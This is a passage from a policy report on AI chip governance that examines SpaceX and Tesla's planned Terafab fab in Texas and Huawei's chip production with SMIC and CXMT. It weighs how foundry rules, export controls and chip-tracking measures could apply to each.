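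In May, SpaceX proposed a much larger complex in Grimes County, a rural area northwest of Houston. County commissioners voted four to one for a tax abatement on 3 June, despite residents' objections to the plant's water use and the size of the incentives. Two school districts backed eight more tax agreements in July. On 6 August, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) put the first phase at more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs, and announced a $30 million state grant.

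Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, confirmed in October that Terafab would license Intel's 14A process, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). Musk's team would build and run the plant. The article also reported talks with TSMC and the first orders to the toolmakers ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron.

These facts are not equally firm. The table sorts them by the kind of evidence behind them.

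| Evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Government filings and announcements | The site, the construction phases and their dates, and the investment SpaceX expects to make |
| Agreements | Local tax relief, the state grant, a "general framework" between SpaceX and Tesla, and the Intel licence that Tan confirmed |
| Press reports | Tool orders, talks with TSMC, and test chips in 2027 |
| Statements of ambition | A terawatt of hardware a year, with most of the chips going into orbit |

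The framework between SpaceX and Tesla commits them to very little. SpaceX said in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it and Tesla would have to negotiate the terms of each project separately, including timetable and spending. In the original filing, quoted in Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026), SpaceX warned that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project. The later Intel licence makes Intel's involvement firmer, but reports of the licence give no price or duration.

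Terafab's timeline is also uncertain. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives 2027 as the target for test chips, but it was published on a general-interest site with no obvious access to the project. According to the Texas Comptroller, who reviews applications for the state's tax programme, construction of the first phase should begin in 2026. By the TSMC chairman's estimates, SpaceX would not finish the building before late 2028 and would reach full production between late 2029 and late 2031. On that schedule, any test chips in 2027 would have to come from an unfinished building or another company's fab.

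### What the cost figures cover

Press reports quote four prices for Terafab, and they describe different things.

| Figure | First appeared | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $20–25 billion | March and April 2026 | The original plan for Austin |
| $55 billion | May 2026 | The initial phases in Grimes County |
| $119 billion | May 2026 | Every phase in Grimes County, if SpaceX builds them all |
| $16.8 billion | August 2026 | The first phase in Grimes County |

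*SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, points out that the announced cost rose about sixfold in eight weeks. Most of that increase seems to reflect a change of plan, since the later figures are for a different site and a much bigger complex. The reported 100 million square feet (about nine square kilometres) is the size of the finished campus, and the first phase would occupy only part of it.

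The first phase would cost $16.8 billion, about two-thirds as much as one of TSMC's new plants in Arizona. If that budget also has to cover memory and packaging lines, the processor fab will be fairly small.

SpaceX would spend the rest slowly. The Texas Comptroller expects the second phase to run from 2029 to 2031 and the fourth to finish in 2036. Spread over the years through 2036, $119 billion is about $11 billion a year. TSMC plans to spend more than five times that in 2026.

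None of these sums would pay for the capacity to make a terawatt of chips a year. If each AI chip draws a kilowatt, a terawatt is a billion chips, nearly 40 times the annual average that Counterpoint Research forecasts for the whole industry. Making that many would take almost 90 fabs like the $25 billion example in the previous section, costing about $2.2 trillion. Reuters' *SpaceX files plan for $55 billion Terafab chip facility in Texas* (2026) reports that analysts thought the capacity Musk described would need far more investment than he had proposed. The first phase is a much better guide to the effect on governance than the terawatt target.

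Subsidies do not explain the project either. The consultancy Strategic Partnerships estimates that the eight school-tax agreements are worth $1.66 billion before any offsets. That is about 1.4% of the project's full cost, whereas Intel received government incentives equal to 11% of its capital spending in 2025.

### Who would own the fab and the designs

SpaceX appears to own the fab. TeraFab AI, LLC applied for the state tax relief, and its *Description of Eligible Property* lists the address of SpaceX's offices in Hawthorne, California. The governor's announcement names SpaceX as the builder and the recipient of the grant. Tesla's share is less clear. AutoTechInsight's *SpaceX and Tesla invest $16.8 billion in Texas AI chip complex* reports that both companies are paying for the first phase, but SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that the two had not settled the financial terms or the intellectual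 property rights.

If a SpaceX subsidiary makes Tesla's processors, Terafab will be a front-end fabricator for those chips under either reading of the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The doubt about in-house fabs would then apply only to chips that SpaceX designs itself.

The government's first list of approved designers included Tesla but not SpaceX. Packaging its chips in Texas would remove SpaceX's main reason to apply for approval.

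The split between SpaceX and Tesla would also leave a partial record of chip sales. Tesla has its own shareholders, and dealings between the two companies already appear in SpaceX's filings. Electrek calculates from those filings that SpaceX and xAI bought about $650 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025. If Terafab sold chips to Tesla, investors would probably learn the total value of those sales each year, but not the number of chips. There would be no such figure for the chips SpaceX kept. Because Musk runs both companies, a regulator should not treat their records as being as independent of each other as TSMC's and Nvidia's.

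### Whether it would have outside customers

The governor's office and SpaceX describe Terafab as a source of chips for Musk's companies, but those companies may not need as many chips as a large fab would make. SpaceX told investors that its two data-centre complexes, Colossus and Colossus II, together provided about one gigawatt of computing power. At a kilowatt per chip, that would power at most a million chips. The example fab in the previous section would make 11.5 million a year, enough to replace every chip in both complexes in about five weeks.

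Tesla's cars and robots would use some of the capacity. Demand for the rest depends on SpaceX's plan for data centres in orbit, with launches of 100 gigawatts of computing a year envisaged in the prospectus. If that plan fails or runs late, Terafab will have expensive idle machines and a strong incentive to sell wafers to other chip designers. It would then be a foundry with a large in-house customer, and its outside sales would create records for part of its output, which a purely in-house fab lacks. Terafab is most likely to stay closed to outside customers if the orbital plan succeeds.

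TSMC could also become a tenant. HardverFokusz.hu reported that TSMC would not license its technology to Terafab but might help build and maintain the plant in return for leasing some of its capacity. *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Musk had denied any takeover and raised the idea of subletting cleanroom space. A tenant would check its own customers and keep its own production records. An inspector checking the whole site's electricity use or deliveries of blank wafers would also have to work out how much each operation had used.

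### Dependence on Intel

Terafab is much less independent than the phrase "in-house fab" suggests, because it licenses its 14A process from Intel, which developed it and will also run it in its own plants. Terafab is also hiring people who know how Intel works. Shilov (2026), in *Tesla hires 17-year Intel veteran responsible for billion-dollar fab startups*, reported in July that Tesla had recruited Gary Jiang, probably to oversee the work on 14A.

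This dependence could last a long time. Terafab's second phase would begin in 2029 and its fourth in 2035, by which time 14A will be old. SpaceX would have to license later processes from Intel, which might stop developing them, or develop its own, which no AI company has done. GlobalFoundries also licensed a process, and gave up on developing a successor.

The licence gives regulators a benchmark for Terafab's reported yields, which outsiders normally lack, because Intel will know what yields 14A achieves in its own plants. If Intel gets 60% on large dies and Terafab reports 40% year after year, a regulator can ask why. The comparison would be weak at first, because a new team could honestly have much lower yields than Intel, but it should improve as Terafab's engineers gain experience.

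Intel might also receive production figures directly. Some technology licences require the licensee to pay a royalty for each unit produced and allow the licensor to audit the count. If the 14A licence works that way, Intel will have a commercial reason to check how many wafers Terafab makes. If it doesn't, a government could still require Intel to report what it learns while supporting the plant.

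### What other suppliers would see

By June, Musk had asked the toolmakers Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research for prices and delivery times, according to Cleanroom Technology's *SpaceX secures tax break for $55bn Terafab semiconductor facility*. A regulator would get early warning of Terafab's approximate capacity from the later orders.

The tax agreements may provide a second record of the equipment. The Texas programme covers newly installed property inside the project's boundary, which can include machinery, so SpaceX will presumably have to declare the machines to get tax relief on them. Local tax officials may then have one of the better lists of what is inside the fab.

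Neither record would show how many chips were finished. The most useful thing to track for that is high-bandwidth memory, which Terafab may have to buy for years. Only three companies make it, and Intel is not one of them, so a licence for Intel's 14A process would not give SpaceX the technology. SpaceX would have to develop its own or license it from one of the three, which are selling everything they can make and have little reason to help a competitor.

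Packaging should be easier to bring in-house because SpaceX expects Intel to contribute its packaging expertise. If Terafab brings processors in-house first, then packaging, then memory, a regulator would still have a good count from at least one outside supplier during Terafab's early years. That would leave some time to write a reporting rule before the last of these counts disappeared.

### Tracking chips in orbit

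SpaceX expects to begin launching AI satellites as early as 2028. They would run on solar power, radiate heat into space, and send their results to the ground through Starlink.

The law on tracking chips barely covers chips launched into space. US export regulations do not count launching a payload into space as an export. The foundry rule's presumption and the Chip Security Act's location checks both depend on an export or a transfer abroad, so they probably would not apply to a chip that SpaceX made in Texas and launched from American soil. Congress could still write a rule for chips in orbit, because under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it.

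In some ways, orbit would be a good place to monitor chips. Nobody can smuggle a chip out of a satellite and sell it in China. Governments and amateur astronomers track large satellites by radar and telescope, and every launch is conspicuous. SpaceX expects its satellites to carry more than 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne. At that density, 100,000 chips, the upper end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model, would weigh about 1,000 tonnes with their satellites. Putting them in orbit would take ten launches of 100 tonnes each, which a company could not do in secret.

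Observers could even estimate how much computing a satellite could do from the size of its solar panels. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, and a panel that turns 30% of it into electricity yields about 0.4 kilowatts per square metre. A satellite with 250 square metres of panels could therefore run at most about 100 one-kilowatt chips. A rival state could make this estimate without SpaceX's cooperation, whereas a data centre on the ground can draw power from a grid that outsiders cannot easily meter. The estimate is an upper limit and would need revising as chips did more work per watt.

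Signal timing would work differently for chips in orbit. One fast reply would show that a chip was close to a ground station, but the chip could be in a satellite overhead or in a nearby warehouse. Using several stations could distinguish the two. A satellite in low orbit travels about 4,500 km in ten minutes, so a chip that gave fast replies to two stations that far apart within ten minutes would almost certainly be in orbit. As on the ground, someone who had copied the chip's secret key could fake the result.

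The main loss when chips go into orbit is physical inspection. After launch, nobody can open the satellite to read serial numbers, scan a processor or check that an off-switch is genuine. An inspector would have to do all of this beforehand, then watch the chips being installed and seal the satellite.

What happens to chips between the fab and the launch pad therefore matters most. SpaceX plans to test its hardware extensively on Earth to screen out chips that would fail early, so Terafab would make more chips than SpaceX launched. A chip unfit for five years in space might still work well in a data centre in Memphis. If SpaceX could write off rejected chips without showing them to anyone, it could build up an unrecorded supply on the ground even if its satellite records were accurate.

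Disposal is simpler to verify. Trackers can confirm that a satellite burned up on re-entry, destroying its chips, which is better evidence than most scrapyards could offer.

Officials also can't tell from a satellite's location how it is being used. A satellite registered in the United States could train a model for SpaceX or run one for a customer in Beijing, and it would look the same from the ground. To regulate use, officials would need the company's usage records or a control built into the chip. Licences for on-chip controls could be sent by radio. The case for a remote off-switch is stronger in orbit than on Earth because officials can't send anyone to unplug the machine, though they could still order SpaceX's staff to shut it down.

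### The companies that kept using foundries

Other AI companies that wanted more control over their chips have mostly designed their own but left manufacturing to others. Google and Amazon have TSMC make their processors. Anthropic is adding a 2-nanometre chip made by Samsung, according to an October headline from HardverFokusz.hu.

OpenAI explored building a network of fabs, which would have been closer to Terafab. By October 2024 it had dropped the idea because of the cost and time involved, and was working on a chip with Broadcom and TSMC. A year later, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans to deploy ten gigawatts of OpenAI's processors by the end of 2029.

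That order is too small to make a dedicated fab profitable, which helps to explain the decision. If each chip draws a kilowatt, ten gigawatts is at most ten million chips, or about three million a year over three and a half years. Although this is one of the largest chip programmes any AI company has announced, it would fill only roughly a quarter of the example fab, which needs to be 78% full to break even.

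Even Musk's companies still use outside foundries. Tesla has a large order with Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas. SpaceX told investors that it expected to keep buying "a significant portion" of its computing hardware from other companies, according to Blockport's *SpaceX S-1 Says Terafab May Make GPUs as AI Demand Rises*. SpaceX also disclosed that it had no long-term contracts with many of its direct chip suppliers. This weakens the argument that SpaceX needs a fab to secure its chip supply, because it could first try long-term contracts, which would be cheaper.

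Today, all these companies design chips that an outside manufacturer makes, and that manufacturer keeps its own records. If Terafab reaches production, SpaceX will also have a supply of chips without such outside records. An investigator who found an unexplained processor in a SpaceX data centre would first have to establish whether it came from Terafab or an outside manufacturer.

### How much one unfinished fab can settle

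Terafab is some evidence that AI companies will consider owning a fab when chips are scarce enough. It is weaker evidence that others will follow, because SpaceX has its own rockets and plans to launch more computing capacity each year than any company now owns. Without that plan, it would have the same trouble as OpenAI keeping a fab busy.

The tax agreements and the Intel licence go beyond what a publicity exercise would need, so Terafab shouldn't be dismissed as one, even though the announcements came as SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. Electrek suspected that Musk had hurried the project out to impress investors.

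Terafab's eventual result may be hard to interpret. It could fail because of low yields, trouble with the satellites or a fall in AI spending, and only a failure from low yields would be strong evidence about whether AI companies can run fabs. Success would show that a rich company can run a fab using Intel's process, but doing so without outside help would be much harder.

The delivery of EUV machines would be the most useful news in the next two years, because a company can cancel an order but seldom installs a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars unless it plans to use it. Terafab's source of memory matters most for governance, because as long as it buys from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, a supplier outside Musk's companies will know roughly how many AI chips it could have finished.

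## Chip production in China outside the foundry rules

Terafab would belong to the company that uses its chips, but it would have to obey American law. Huawei, by contrast, buys its AI processors from a separate foundry, SMIC, and no American regulator can inspect that foundry or demand its records. In China, a large supply of AI chips has already moved outside US-led rules with relatively little vertical integration.

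### Who owns what

CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, and a smaller company, XMC, supply some of the memory for Huawei's Ascend chips. SMIC and CXMT also have other customers. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's advanced capacity could stop Cambricon, one of Huawei's rivals, from tripling its output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 but only 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others compete for it.

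Huawei is also building its own fabs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that export controls cover only some of them, and that Huawei works with SMIC on process technology. The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* adds that Huawei launched a toolmaker, SiCarrier, and that its fabs might match or exceed SMIC's capacity by 2026. That forecast was probably too optimistic, because Epoch AI still treats SMIC as the main maker of Huawei's 2026 chips.

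Some fabs and toolmakers are under common ownership, but the links between Huawei, SMIC and CXMT are mostly commercial and backed by the state. State investors are among SMIC's largest shareholders, while Huawei says its employees own it. TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026) connects Huawei's recovery in chips to China's self-reliance plan and to state-backed partnerships. Beijing can steer SMIC's capacity towards Huawei without merging the two companies.

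### How much computing power Huawei produces

Epoch AI has the most detailed estimate for 2026, based on how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would support. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. By theoretical speed, its output would equal 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, that share rises only to 6%.

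The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes very high production for Huawei, at two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's computing power would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, down from 5% in 2025.

Revenue offers a rough check on the number of chips. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If Huawei sold 1.5 million chips, $12 billion would work out to $8,000 each, far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the best model. The gap could arise because most Ascends are cheaper models and Huawei may keep some for its own cloud business. But Huawei could also be shipping fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates.

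Huawei is doing well in China. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in the autumn that its Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's there, although ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) notes that he relied on Huawei's own data. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is zero. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported that Huawei had brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters but admitted that it could not meet demand.

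A 4% share is small commercially but could matter a great deal to a treaty. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to almost 900,000 H100s, while Barnett's upper figure for a frontier training run is 100,000 processors. Half of the new Ascends are a model meant for running AI systems, not training them, and excluding those leaves about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

Training models on Huawei's Ascend chips has proved harder. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on them and went back to Nvidia's chips, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so the chips' theoretical speed probably overstates their performance in practice.

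### The limit set by lithography

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, exposing the same layer several times with slightly different masks. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by only 20%, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made EUV machines until after 2030. TSMC will keep improving too, so SMIC is likely to stay at about half of TSMC's density.

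Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes yields, but yield probably explains why the latest Ascend uses smaller dies. The 2025 model used two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them made by TSMC. The 2026 model, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC and uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres. At the earlier example's rate of 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, about 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with about 45% of the smaller ones. SMIC's real defect rate could be higher or lower.

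Even poor yields would not explain the shortage of Ascends. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million dies. About 143 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If only one in five worked, SMIC would have to start about 6,200 wafers a month, roughly a tenth of the 60,000 a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. The lack of EUV machines limits the quality of each chip much more than the number Huawei can make.

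Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, and its next is meant to link 8,192. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive. However, chips that are far apart in such a large system communicate more slowly, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much that matters.

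### The limit set by memory

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) determines how many chips Huawei can make. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026, and estimates that little of the memory in that year's output will be both advanced and Chinese-made.

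| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei could not legally buy today. If it used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

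SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its monthly wafer starts for HBM from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would then shrink from 73 times to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from about 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, counting only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM.

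Smuggling would help Huawei, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

### What the three governance tools can do

Requiring foundries to check their customers does not work at SMIC, because SMIC supplies Huawei knowingly. US rules can cover goods made abroad with American tools, as in the Bosch case, but BIS cannot send an inspector to check whether SMIC complies.

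The Foundry Due Diligence Rule still affects Huawei indirectly, through TSMC. Many of Huawei's 2025 chips contained dies that TSMC had made before the Sophgo diversion was discovered. Foundries outside the rule are poor substitutes for those it covers, so customer checks at TSMC can limit the quality of Huawei's chips even though they don't apply to SMIC.

Location rules have even less effect. The Chip Security Act would apply to chips exported under American controls, which do not cover a chip that goes from a Shanghai fab to a Chinese data centre. China could keep a good register of its own without sharing it.

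China has also proposed export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported in October that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for computing clusters. The controls could apply to Huawei's methods for linking thousands of chips, which are its main technical strength. But they would serve Beijing's purposes, and other governments would not learn from them how many chips SMIC makes.

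On-chip mechanisms would need Beijing's consent, because Huawei designs the chips and signs their firmware. With that consent, they might spread quickly, because the government could order Huawei to add a usage counter and SMIC to refuse any design without one. But a foreign inspector would then have the same difficulty as at an in-house fab. The state could also order both companies to give the same false account, and comparing their records would not expose it.

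### What equipment controls have achieved

Governments can still restrict the things China has to buy abroad: lithography machines, spare parts, maintenance and memory. These controls require cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but not from SMIC or Huawei.

The controls have clearly held back the quality of Chinese chips. The Ascend 950DT has roughly half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. But the controls have not stopped SMIC from adding capacity. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced lines would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, largely with foreign machines that the rules did not keep out.

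The MATCH Act is meant to close this gap. Its main target is immersion DUV machines, which SMIC uses to make its 7-nanometre chips. China has no domestic equivalent for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. After its sponsors dropped a type of etching tool, the amended bill would ban only these machines throughout China. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, stricter rules would apply to every facility run by SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other Chinese chipmakers.

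Including CXMT could matter more than including SMIC. SMIC already has more advanced capacity than Huawei's chips need, while CXMT's expansion would relieve the memory shortage. Memory makers also use DUV machines.

The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would work in stages. Agencies would have 90 days to list the equipment and factories that matter most. American diplomats would ask allied governments to adopt matching controls. If any had not done so after 240 days, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from those countries, for example by restricting the American parts inside it. One extension of up to 60 days would be possible. (Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) gives the period as 150 days, probably from another version.)

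The bill would also require a licence to service machines already in the listed factories, which ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* considers its critical feature. Unlike a ban on sales, this requirement would affect fabs that already have their machines. ChinaTalk also points out that a future president could not reverse the controls alone, because Congress would have written them into law. Under the House version, though, the law would expire after five years.

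Chinese companies could use the 240 days before the deadline to stockpile machines and parts, as they did with memory. The House text acknowledges this risk in the clause that allows a further delay.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Like the Chip Security Act, it was due to go into the annual defence bill, but it may be left out. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act too broad and expected it to slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time.

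The Dutch government is lobbying to have the bill removed. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands would not let another country dictate its policies, according to Xinhua. The Netherlands also has a financial stake, since China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales. If Washington imposed the controls over Dutch objections, it might lose some of the goodwill it needs to enforce them.

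### Whether the controls sped up Chinese production

Some critics think export controls destroy the concentration that makes them work. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country. Nvidia has argued that the controls pushed Chinese customers towards Huawei. ASML has warned that a blockade would hasten the development of Chinese chipmaking equipment, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Both companies lose sales to the controls, so their support for this view is not strong evidence for it.

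Yoon and colleagues' model is less one-sided than this argument suggests. In the model, lax controls fail too, because companies keep getting around them. The best controls are moderately strict and don't cost the regulated companies too much. A model like this can show that strict controls might backfire, but not whether current controls are strict enough to backfire.

The opposing view is that China wanted its own chip industry anyway and that the controls slowed it down. The dates support the first claim. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made domestic chips a priority in its *Made in China 2025* plan in 2015. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. SMIC was already making some 7-nanometre chips by the summer of 2022, a few months before the United States imposed broad controls that October.

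The controls began before October 2022: the United States restricted sales to Huawei from 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Until then, Huawei had bought its most advanced chips, including early Ascends, from TSMC and had little commercial reason to use SMIC's older technology. The restrictions gave it one, so the case that controls sped up the move to domestic fabs is strongest for Huawei.

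Memory is a similar case. Chinese chip designers bought Samsung's HBM in bulk until the United States stopped them in December 2024. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to increase its HBM wafers sixfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. CXMT might have entered this market even without the controls, because HBM is scarce worldwide, but it would have had to compete with Samsung for Huawei's orders.

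Output figures suggest that export controls have slowed Chinese chip production. Huawei's production nearly doubled in 2026, but much of what it made in 2025 and 2026 contained dies from TSMC or memory from South Korea, so the total overstates China's progress in domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations also projected that Huawei would lose ground to Nvidia, even under generous assumptions. Without the controls, SMIC could have bought EUV machines and would probably make better chips today.

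In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming refusal of applications to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China and began considering them case by case (Federal Register, 2026). If the ban were the only reason to buy Ascends, demand for them should then have fallen. Instead, Huawei expected its revenue to rise by 60%. This is a weak test, though, because the new rule's conditions are demanding. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and exports of a product to China cannot exceed half of its American sales. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) also attributes Nvidia's retreat partly to Beijing's push for self-reliance, which a licence from Washington does not change.

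The two sides are partly measuring different things. The controls seem to have reduced how many good chips China has, while increasing the share of its AI chips that Chinese companies make. Someone who mainly wants to keep China behind can reasonably call that a success. But it is worse for a future treaty, because a larger share of China's computing power comes from factories whose records no outsider can see. Nvidia chips made at TSMC would at least have been counted before they left Taiwan.

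*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article's argument that Chinese engineers learn to do more with fewer chips because of controls. This may be true, but it concerns how efficiently developers train models and is not evidence that SMIC or CXMT advanced faster.

### What a fab in Texas would not share with SMIC

SMIC has most of the features that make TSMC useful to a regulator. It is separate from the companies that design its chips, it serves competing customers, and it presumably knows its own yields. These features don't help an American regulator. Terafab would lack them, but a US court could order it to hand over its records, and Congress could put inspectors inside it.

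Waiting for the market to correct the problem would also not work in China, though it might in Texas. The example fab in the cost section needed to be 78% full to break even, and a private owner who could not manage that would eventually close it or sell capacity to outsiders. Chinese fabs can survive much worse results because the state can cover their losses and because Chinese AI developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips will buy expensive substitutes. By Epoch AI's figures, the Ascend 950DT offers less than a third as much theoretical speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

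Foreign toolmakers should keep their leverage over Terafab, because SpaceX has no reason to develop its own lithography machines as long as ASML will sell to it. By contrast, each new restriction on SMIC gives China more reason to replace the foreign supplier affected. Equipment controls are therefore likely to become less effective as Chinese toolmakers improve, although for EUV that will probably take until after 2030.

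China's advanced chip production, like the rest of the industry's, is concentrated in a few companies, and a handful of SMIC and CXMT plants carry out most of the critical steps. This would make inspections easier if Beijing ever agreed to them, because there would be few sites to visit. Huawei's own fabs would add to that number, and outsiders know less about them than about the other sites.
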